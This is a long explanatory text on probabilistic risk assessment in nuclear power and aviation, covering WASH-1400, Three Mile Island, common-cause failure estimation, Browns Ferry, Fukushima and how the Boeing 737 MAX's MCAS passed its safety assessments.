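For the last row, the analyst has to combine the two fault trees before calculating, because one power failure disables both systems. The power supply contributes 10⁻⁴ by itself, and the other causes add 9 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.02, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The total, 1.18 × 10⁻⁴, is about six times the 2 × 10⁻⁵ obtained by multiplying the two failure probabilities, 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 100.

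Adding the three core-damage rows gives a core damage frequency of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year from this initiating event, or once in about 195,000 years. The analyst repeats the work for other initiating events and adds the results.

Nearly four-fifths of the risk in the example comes from operator error when switching to recirculation. High-pressure pumps that never failed would reduce the core damage frequency by less than a tenth of one per cent, while halving the probability of a switching error, through better training or a clearer procedure, would reduce it by almost 40%. The estimated frequency could easily be several times too high or too low, but the ranking of the contributors to risk would stay the same even with quite large errors in the data.

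### From a damaged core to people outside

The example is a Level 1 PRA, which estimates the frequency of core damage. Level 2 adds how much radioactive material would escape from the containment, and when. Level 3 adds the consequences, such as deaths, injuries and economic losses.

The first study to go through all three was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The AEC had launched it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 60 people worked on it for three years, and it cost about $4 million. They studied Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, two plants that were about to start operating and that represented the two main types of American reactor.

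One of the accidents analyzed for Surry shows how the levels connect. The team estimated that the plant would lose grid power about 0.2 times a year. The emergency heat-removal system would then have a 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ probability of failing, and the probability that grid power would not return within about an hour was 0.2. Multiplying the three gives 6 × 10⁻⁶ core melts per year.

The middle number already reflected the heat-removal system's dependence on grid power. With grid power, the same system would fail only 4 times in 100,000. Without it, the electric pumps relied on diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared one of these generators, which could serve only one reactor at a time.

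For Level 2, the team estimated that in about half of these melts, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, power would not return in time to run the containment's safeguards. In roughly six out of ten of those cases, the pressure would burst the containment and cause a large release, at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. In another two out of ten, the molten fuel would melt through the floor, and the soil would trap most of the radioactivity.

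Level 3 matched the possible releases with weather records and census data in 140,000 combinations. For each reactor, the team estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt and a 1 in 3 million chance per year of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards. On these figures, only about one melt in 150 would kill that many people early. The team separately estimated the cancers that would appear later.

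### What Rasmussen's team found

The team had planned to use only fault trees. They found that fault trees worked well for single systems but poorly for accidents in which several systems interact, so they used event trees to link the fault trees.

The results moved attention away from the largest pipe breaks. These are the estimates for Surry:

| Diameter of the break | Breaks per reactor-year | Core melts per reactor-year |
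|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

About 2% or 3% of breaks would lead to a melt, whatever their size. Small breaks contributed most to the risk of a melt because they were more frequent, and the high-pressure systems that handled them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure systems that handled large breaks.

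Most of the risk at Peach Bottom came from transients, disturbances that require a shutdown and happen about ten times a year. Pipe breaks contributed very little. The systems that remove decay heat would fail 1.6 times in a million demands, so ten demands a year give about 2 × 10⁻⁵ core melts a year. Transients had attracted less attention than pipe ruptures because they were so routine.

Human error was important too. After a large break at Surry, recirculation depended on an operator lining up the system correctly, and the chance of a mistake accounted for much of the system's estimated failure probability.

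The study also found a specific weakness at Surry, where two valves in series kept high-pressure reactor water out of a low-pressure system that led outside the containment. If one valve had failed unnoticed and the other then ruptured, radioactivity would bypass the containment. This accident had a frequency of only 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, but it was the main contributor to the largest releases. Testing each valve separately every month would have made it about 20 times less likely.

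In this case engineers used PRA to decide which component test to do. PRA also depended on component tests. Rasmussen's team generally used failure rates that assumed suppliers had properly designed and qualified equipment for nuclear service. They had a selection of components, systems and structures checked, but for the rest they assumed the equipment had passed its qualification test.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

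The study's executive summary presented the results very confidently. It compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteors, and claimed that other kinds of accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. Congress was uneasy, and the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

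Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method and urged regulators to use it. But they thought the study's executive summary claimed far too much, especially since the study covered only two reactors. They also doubted the weather model and considered the evacuation assumptions too optimistic. They thought the study team had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and had considered only reactors running at full power.

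Lewis explained the main objection on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said the panel had no reason to believe that Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, "but we were sure that they greatly understated the uncertainty". This criticism was easy to misread as a finding that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. Newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the study.

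Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that supplied water to its steam generators had stopped, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and operators who misunderstood the situation shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

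The Three Mile Island accident began with a transient. A valve stuck open, which had the same effect as a small pipe break, and human error made the accident much worse. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's credibility. But Bartel notes that the study included no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed, and that Three Mile Island's reactor design differed from Surry's.

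The accident supports the study's ranking of dangers much better than its overall core-melt rate. US commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years when the study appeared. If the total had reached 500 by the time of the accident, the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years would have implied only a 2.5% chance of a core melt by then. One accident cannot settle the rate, but it gives some reason to think the true rate was higher, at least for the plants of the time.

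The NRC then paid for research on fires, earthquakes and human reliability. Plant owners began commissioning their own PRAs. An early NRC guide to the method mentions those for Zion, Indian Point and Limerick, which the industry carried out in response to concern about plants near large populations.

In December 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, which covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom again. The analysts had 15 more years of data, and they answered the Lewis panel's main complaint by giving ranges, based partly on formal interviews with experts. For accidents at Surry that started with failures inside the plant, the mean core damage frequency was 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year, with a 90% range from about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. For Peach Bottom the mean was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC said it had a special committee review the work because the results would play a large part in its policy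 on severe accidents.

Some 40 years after WASH-1400 was published, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel who later ran the NRC's research office, thought that the report had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His assessment is fair for accidents that begin inside the plant, but not for earthquakes.

### One plant model, many specialists

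Different specialists analyse different hazards. Systems engineers usually start with internal events such as pipe breaks and equipment failures. Fire engineers work out where a fire could start, how it would spread and which cables it would burn. For earthquakes, seismologists estimate how often shaking of each strength will occur, and structural engineers estimate how likely each building or component is to fail under that shaking. Flood specialists make similar estimates for water levels.

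Analyses of hazards such as fires and floods can all use the same event trees and fault trees, because these hazards damage the core by disabling the same safeguards. Rasmussen's team had already made this argument about external events. In the invented plant, a fire that burned the cables of the shared power supply would change one entry in the fault trees from "1 in 10,000" to "failed". The probability of losing both injection systems after a pipe break would then rise from about 1 in 8,500 to certainty. The fire engineer can supply that entry without understanding the injection systems, but somebody has to know which cables serve them.

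A poor input to the shared model can make its risk estimate wrong. For earthquakes, Rasmussen's team reasoned that a core melt would generally require two systems to fail. In an earthquake of the strength that reactors were designed for, each system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance of both failing was therefore 1 in a million if the failures were independent and 1 in 1,000 if they were completely dependent. Lacking a better basis for an estimate, the team took the value midway between these two on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000. After doing the same for stronger earthquakes, they estimated roughly 10⁻⁷ core melts per reactor-year and concluded that earthquakes contributed little to the risk.

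NUREG-1150 put Surry's mean seismic core damage frequency at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year using Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's estimates of ground shaking, and at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ using the Electric Power Research Institute's. Even the lower value is 250 times the 1975 estimate.

These figures also show why people disagree about adding results across hazards. The frequencies of separate initiating events can simply be added. Fires contributed about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at Surry. With Livermore's seismic estimate, the total for internal events, fire and earthquakes is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and earthquakes cause 70% of it. With the institute's estimate, the total is 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, and earthquakes cause a third. An owner with a limited budget might make different improvements depending on which seismic estimate it used.

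Adding the results is still useful because a safety goal for the whole plant means little if each hazard has its own allowance and nobody checks the total. But the results are not directly comparable. Analysts of internal events have decades of failure records and try to be realistic, while fire and seismic analysts often have less data and make more pessimistic assumptions. The sum therefore mixes best guesses with cautious upper estimates, and a large cautious estimate can hide a real weakness elsewhere.

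NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty in PRA, allows analysts to add the results for different hazards. It advises them to examine what drives each result, and how realistic it is, before comparing a total with a limit. This approach seems right, although the person combining the results must still make a judgement that can't be reduced to a formula.

### Using the numbers beside the rules

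The NRC calls its current approach "risk-informed" to make clear that PRA results are not the only basis for its decisions. Its 1995 policy statement supported wider use of PRA, where methods and data allowed, to complement the deterministic rules and defence in depth.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, first published in 1998, explains how a plant owner can use PRA to justify a change to the plant's licence. The change must preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins, increase risk only slightly, and come with a plan to monitor its effects. It must also comply with existing rules unless the owner requests an exemption. The NRC generally treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ per year as very small. It may accept an increase of up to 10⁻⁵ per year if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ per year. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower.

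Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to test the recirculation valve less often, which would raise its failure probability from 10 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. Core damage frequency would rise by 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is within the lowest band. The owner would still have to show that the change met the other conditions.

Such small differences are only useful if the PRA is sound, so Regulatory Guide 1.200 addresses its quality. Usually, a team of outside analysts peer-reviews the PRA against a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), and records where the PRA falls short. NRC staff can then concentrate on the assumptions that matter for the decision.

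When the National Research Council reviewed the practice in 2014, the NRC did not require plants already operating to have a PRA, though every plant had one. Most covered Level 1 and part of Level 2. They generally covered external hazards only to a limited extent, and only a few included external floods or the risks while a reactor is shut down. The NRC examined a PRA in detail only if the owner used it to support a change in the licence, so some might never have been reviewed in detail. The NRC also maintained its own simpler risk model of each plant, whose results its staff could compare with the owner's.

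Critics also objected to the content. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the assessments assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience shows. In the invented plant, core damage frequency would more than double if operators made the switching error three times as often as assumed.

### Part 53

PRA has a larger role in Part 53, the NRC's newest licensing rules. The agency finalised them in late March 2026, after Congress called for a framework suited to reactors other than the usual water-cooled types. They took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Developers can still use the two older routes, Parts 50 and 52, instead.

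Part 52 already required Level 1 and Level 2 PRAs for new plants, covering internal and external events and all modes of operation. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), describes the PRA's role as largely complementary under the older routes but central under Part 53.

Much of the thinking came from the Licensing Modernization Project, which Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) traces to joint work by the NRC, reactor developers and the Department of Energy. Under the project's method, designers use PRA to help select the accidents the plant must withstand, decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment, and judge whether defence in depth is adequate. Under the older approach, a scenario missing from the PRA might still appear on the regulator's list of design-basis accidents. An omission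 is more serious when designers use the PRA to help select those accidents, and new designs have little operating experience that could reveal it.

The rules for licensing reactors are still changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation. In October it completed a narrower rule that lets developers use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors built under the Departments of Energy and War to support an application for a commercial plant (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

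Applicants must still show that the commercial plant meets the NRC's requirements, and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A demonstration reactor in a desert could provide good data on how its pumps and valves behave, but little about the safety of the same design beside a river that floods.

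## Why do safeguards that pass separately fail together?

Safeguards that pass separately can fail together when their failures are dependent, meaning that one is more likely to fail when another has failed. For example, a flooding river could stop every pump in a plant on the same day, and nobody could predict that from the pumps' test reports. Suppose two pumps each fail on 1 demand in 100. The plant always has a working pump if they never fail on the same demand, but it has none on 1 demand in 100 if they always fail together. Testing each pump separately would give the same results in both cases, and in every case in between.

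### How one failure becomes several

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several parts fail, which defeats redundancy. A mechanic who misreads a drawing may set the same valve wrongly on both pumps, and two identical pumps share any design flaw. Failures can also cascade, as when a pipe bursts and the water shorts out a switchboard in the next room. Two working systems may also stop because they need the same resource, such as a power supply, a cooled room or a maintenance crew. The FAA's examples include a protective device that disconnects several subsystems when it overheats, and a sensor that feeds data to multiple systems, which was a central problem in the 737 MAX crashes.

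These categories overlap, but analysts find them in different ways. A shared power supply appears on the wiring diagram, so the analyst can include it in the fault trees. Finding a cascade requires someone who knows which equipment is installed close together. The mechanic's mistake isn't on any drawing, and analysts usually have to use past failures to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

### The beta factor

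The simplest way to include shared causes in a calculation is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a part's failures that also disable its twin. If each pump fails with probability Q, then:

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 925, which is about eleven times the 1 in 10,000 expected if the failures were independent.

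| Beta | Both pumps fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,000 demands |
| 2% | 3,400 demands |
| 5% | 1,700 demands |
| 10% | 925 demands |

Even a beta of 1% doubles the rate at which both pumps fail. At 10%, shared causes produce more than nine-tenths of these double failures. Halving each pump's failure probability would then cut double failures only to about half, compared with a quarter if the pumps were independent. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. The chance of losing all three would be about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million for independent pumps.

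*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives general estimates for US nuclear plants based on failures from 1997 to 2015. About 2% of failure events in a group of two parts disable both, and about 0.5% of those in a group of three disable all three. A third part therefore helps, but much less than it would if the parts failed independently.

### Where the values come from

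One plant can't measure its own beta in a reasonable time. Under the rule for tests without failures, it would need about 2,800 joint demands without a double failure to show that both pumps fail together less than once in 925 demands. At one test a month, that would take more than 230 years.

Shared-cause failures are rare, so analysts pool reports from many plants. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of these failures for the NRC. Ma and Kvarfordt had about 340 independent failures and only four shared-cause events for motor-driven pumps that failed to start between 2006 and 2020. They combined these data with the general estimates and concluded that about 1.1% of failure events in a pair of pumps disable both, with a 90% range from 0.17% to 2.6%.

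Because an event that disables both pumps counts as two pump failures, this figure converts to a beta of about 2%, with a range from 0.3% to 5%. For the two pumps in the example, the chance of a double failure would be between 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 1,700. The 10% used above is therefore high for pumps at American plants, but some equipment has a higher beta. When extreme conditions clog the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, about 15% of failure events in a pair of screens block both.

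The cause of failure matters as well as the type of part. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report that the 1.1% for pumps rises to about 3.5% when counting only failures with environmental causes, such as heat, vibration and debris. A single average may therefore be too low for a plant with dirty water.

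The estimates also depend on judgement. Two analysts classify each event and other experts review it, but Ma, Atwood and Schroeder acknowledge in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (2021) that people can interpret the same report differently. Data are also getting scarcer, with 164 shared-cause events in the database for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety but makes the estimates harder to update, and the 2026 paper suggests that analysts may need a new method.

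The database excludes some of the worst dependencies by design. It leaves out failures caused by equipment outside a part's own boundary, so it would not normally count a pump that stops because a cable burned elsewhere in the plant. It also collects events one reactor at a time. Analysts have to model fires, floods and links between reactors separately, and the two accidents below show what can happen when they don't.

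### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975, two reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama were running at full power while a third was under construction. Cables ran from the control room down into a cable spreading room, then through a wall into the reactor building. Workers had opened the seal around the cables in this wall to add more cables. The NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975), a bulletin to plant owners, describes how the workers checked a temporary seal for leaks by watching a candle flame beside it. The seal was highly combustible, and it caught fire at about 12:20 p.m.

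Air pressure was slightly higher on the workers' side of the wall, so a draught pulled the fire through into the reactor building. The workers fought the flames they could see and apparently didn't realise the fire was spreading on the other side. About 20 minutes after the fire started, controls and instruments for the emergency cooling systems began behaving strangely. According to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, operators shut down the reactor at 12:51. Three minutes later they lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems. At 1:00 the main steam valves closed, which cut off the steam that drove the reactor's normal water supply.

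The plant had two separate divisions of safety equipment, so that one could take over if the other failed, but the fire damaged cables for both. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. In Unit 1, the water level fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency cooling systems, to push water in. The control rod system's pumps also supplied some water.

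The local fire department arrived at 1:45 p.m., but plant staff thought it too risky to use water near the cables. The staff allowed water at about 7 p.m., and the fire was out within the hour. The NRC counted more than 1,600 damaged cables, 628 of them important to safety.

The damage to machinery was slight. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Proposed Restoration and Operational Testing of Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1976) mentions only minor damage to piping and reports no evidence of significant structural damage. The emergency pumps might have passed a bench test that afternoon.

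Within two weeks the NRC told the owners of all operating reactors to review how they controlled such work, including whether someone was watching the adjacent areas. Owners also had to check that their emergency procedures covered other ways to cool the reactor if the normal and preferred backup systems were lost. The larger change came in November 1980, when the agency issued detailed fire rules, known as Appendix R, for plants already operating (NRC, *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest*, 2014). Owners had to keep redundant safety cables and equipment at least 20 feet apart, or protect them with fire barriers and active fire protection. Forty years after the fire, some owners were still rebuilding parts of their plants or designing alternatives, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

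Engineers had already recognised the need to separate redundant cables. An industry standard and NRC guidance on the independence of electrical systems both date from 1974, but Browns Ferry received its construction permit in 1966.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid. The three of its six reactors that were running shut down as designed, and emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded generators and switchboards across the site. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* notes that the plant was designed to rely on batteries for up to eight hours while workers restored another source of power. Workers took nine days to restore it, and by then three reactor cores had overheated.

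One diesel generator at Unit 6 kept running, and operators connected it to Unit 5 as well. In its risk studies, the owner had counted on this kind of help from a neighbouring reactor.

Those studies put the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per reactor per year at full power, according to the National Research Council. If the reactors were independent, three of them would melt down in the same year about once in 10¹⁸ years, or about 70 million times the age of the universe. Nobody at the company is known to have claimed this. The studies covered each reactor separately and did not address several melting down together.

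They also left out earthquakes, floods and other external events. Japanese civil engineers had published a method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants in 2002 and drafted a probabilistic one by 2009. But in March 2011 there were still no guidelines for including tsunamis in a plant's PRA. Some specialists studied waves and others studied equipment failures, and no standard connected their results. Since 2003 the regulator had let plant owners decide whether to do a PRA at all.

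The Atomic Energy Society of Japan started work on tsunami risk assessment two months after the accident and published its report that December. A new Japanese regulator took over in September 2012. American plants acquired portable pumps and generators, known as FLEX equipment, which don't depend on the plant's installed power. The reliability of this equipment is still uncertain. The NRC pointed out that, for one type of pump, an industry study had data on only two pumps, both at the same site.

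Estimates of failures shared between reactors have improved more slowly. Some American risk models include such failures for diesel generators and water pumps, but use values taken from failures within a single reactor. Many analysts think these values are too high, because equipment at different reactors usually has less in common. That seems plausible for maintenance mistakes, but much less so for a flood. In July 2026 Ma and colleagues described plans for a limited study that would search for shared-cause events across whole sites.

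### Aviation's three checks on independence

Aircraft manufacturers face the same problem whenever they multiply failure probabilities. In the earlier brake example, each of the two modes was allowed to fail once in 3,000 flights, provided their failures were independent. If 1% of failures disabled both modes, the rate of losing both would be more than 30 times the limit.

The FAA therefore wants studies of whether the systems are independent, and its guidance describes three. One of these, zonal safety analysis, examines the aeroplane one area at a time, such as the bay that holds the landing gear. The analyst looks for equipment that could interfere with its neighbours and for mistakes that installers or mechanics could make. For example, the suppliers of a hydraulic line and an electrical cable may each know their own part thoroughly without knowing that a loose clamp could let the two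 rub together.

Particular risk analysis starts with an event outside the systems, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike, lightning or leaking fluid, and follows it through everything it could affect. For a burst tyre, analysts work out where the fragments could go and which lines and cables run through that space. If both brake modes have hydraulic lines beside the same wheel, one burst tyre could disable both. The brake team could miss this even if its fault tree was correct.

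In common mode analysis, analysts return to the fault trees and check whether the failures they treated as independent really are. The two brake modes might use valves from the same faulty batch, or contain software written from the same mistaken requirement. One mechanic might service both on the same night. Analysts need to know what is inside equipment from several suppliers, who may not know that they bought the same part from the same factory.

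The FAA counts multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer shows they are independent. This is stricter than the nuclear approach of estimating how much dependence remains. But the FAA's rule relies on people thinking of the right connections to check, and finding no dependence may only mean that they didn't look hard enough.

### Causes nobody has thought of

One objection to all these methods is that an analyst can't include a shared cause that nobody has imagined. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) says that many things that seemed evident after the fire "were not evident previously". A beta factor partly answers this objection because it is based on failures from all recorded causes, including ones that no analyst had put in a fault tree. But fifteen years of records are unlikely to contain a flood that happens once in a thousand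 years.

Engineers can also use different kinds of equipment for the same job, a defence called diversity that doesn't require a complete list of causes. At Browns Ferry, a cooling system with a steam-driven pump kept Unit 2 cool for the first hour, and Unit 1 survived because its ordinary pumps could do an emergency job. But a steam-driven pump and an electric one in the same basement can flood together, and Butler and Finelli's work on software showed how hard it is to prove that different versions of a program fail independently. Different equipment also needs different spare parts and procedures, which gives mechanics more chances to make mistakes.

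Safety margins can also help against some surprises. The FAA lists them among its design principles to allow for conditions that nobody has defined or could foresee. A stronger beam can carry an extra load whatever the reason for it. Margins help less when protection fails suddenly at a threshold, as a sea wall does when water comes over the top. At Fukushima, batteries that lasted twice as long as planned would still have run out more than eight days too early.

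The remaining defence is to learn from incidents. The fall in shared-cause failures at American plants suggests that this has worked well for common problems, though the counts alone can't show which improvements were responsible. When Ma and Kvarfordt grouped the events by what could have prevented them, better maintenance accounted for the most, ahead of more monitoring and more diverse equipment. Rare disasters provide fewer lessons. Regulators can learn more by studying near misses and other countries' accidents, but each plant's owner still has to work out which of its safeguards the same event could disable.

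## How did the Boeing 737 MAX pass its safety assessments?

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after Boeing completed safety assessments of the whole aeroplane and its systems. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents one sensor gave a false reading, and software that few pilots knew about responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

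### What MCAS was for

The MAX is an update of an aeroplane first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous model, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. Their size and position change how the aeroplane handles when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is high. FAA (2020) explains that in some conditions, such as approaching a stall, the control column would have felt lighter than regulations allow.

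Boeing's answer included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder on the control column. Pilots normally use the stabiliser for trim, setting it so that the aeroplane holds its attitude without constant force on the column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface at the back of the stabiliser.

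Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move the stabiliser further. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote in a letter introducing its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that MCAS had changed from a fairly benign system to a much more aggressive one. His team included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

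The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor read too high while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but using the switches also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

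### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 20 degrees too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair. MCAS activated several times before the crew cut electric power to the stabiliser and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. A third pilot riding in the cockpit had recognised the problem, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The captain reported some of the warnings to maintenance staff but did not mention cutting the power.

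The next day, a different crew flew the same aeroplane out of Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few activations, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The crew knew about the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second MCAS activation. But the aeroplane was still trimmed nose-down, and with the electric trim off they could correct this only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force as speed increases. Flight recorder data show the electric trim working again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated once more, and the aeroplane dived into the ground, killing all 157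 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

### Why Boeing rated the failure "major"

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing identified two such hazards in normal flight, including one in which MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. It classed both as "major", the middle of the five severity classes.

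To check the rating, Boeing had pilots respond to the failure in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

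A real sensor failure would have other effects too. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, went off around take-off on both accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were too low, triggering alerts that they disagreed with the first officer's. All this happened before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. The crews therefore faced several apparent problems with different checklists, while the simulator pilots faced only one.

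Another alert could have pointed more directly to the sensor. Boeing intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

Boeing's rating rested on assumptions that it used for flight controls on all its models. The NTSB lists four:

1. Pilots will readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
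2. Overriding it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
4. Trained crews will follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time. On Flight 610, the first MCAS activation lasted ten seconds.

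The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews constantly watched their autopilots. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer, even for events they expected.

Boeing had also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because it expected the pilot to fully re-trim the aeroplane each time. Pilots who later tried this in the simulator for the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found that keeping control took considerable attention and constant use of the trim switches.

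### What followed from the rating

The severity class determined how strictly Boeing had to check every system that supported MCAS. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the permitted probability would have been 10,000 times lower. The ban on single failures would also have applied, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor, however reliable it was.

When Boeing redesigned MCAS after the accidents, the new safety analysis also required more rigorous development assurance, and the supplier had to meet the objectives for the highest software level.

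Boeing rated one MCAS failure condition "hazardous", so its probability could not exceed 10⁻⁷. Its analysis multiplied the probability of the system failing by 1 in 1,000, the assumed probability that the aeroplane would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system itself could then fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this kind of calculation.

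### Who was looking at the whole aeroplane?

Boeing had an analysis for tracing failures across the aeroplane's systems. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That case was already rated catastrophic, so engineers did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. But a single false reading is much more likely than both sensors failing, and MCAS had made it far more dangerous. The analysis was an internal document that Boeing did not have to submit to the FAA.

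The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The description and safety analysis of MCAS were spread over several documents, many of them revised from 737 NG documents. Boeing also did not keep these documents up to date with the design. The safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS operated only at high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aeroplane with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the 2016 change, but the hazard ratings stayed the same.

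Some of this fragmentation came from the changed-product rule, which covers new versions of aeroplanes that regulators have already approved. The manufacturer must show that the changes, and any areas they affect, comply with the rules, but does not have to reassess the rest of the aeroplane. The review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for individual changes but not for their cumulative effects.

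The angle-of-attack sensors counted as neither changed nor affected because they were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, even though they could now trigger MCAS. The team recommended that assessments also cover areas "affecting a change".

The FAA raised the problem of cumulative effects while assessing how much extra training 737 pilots would need for the MAX. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering them and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument in January 2016.

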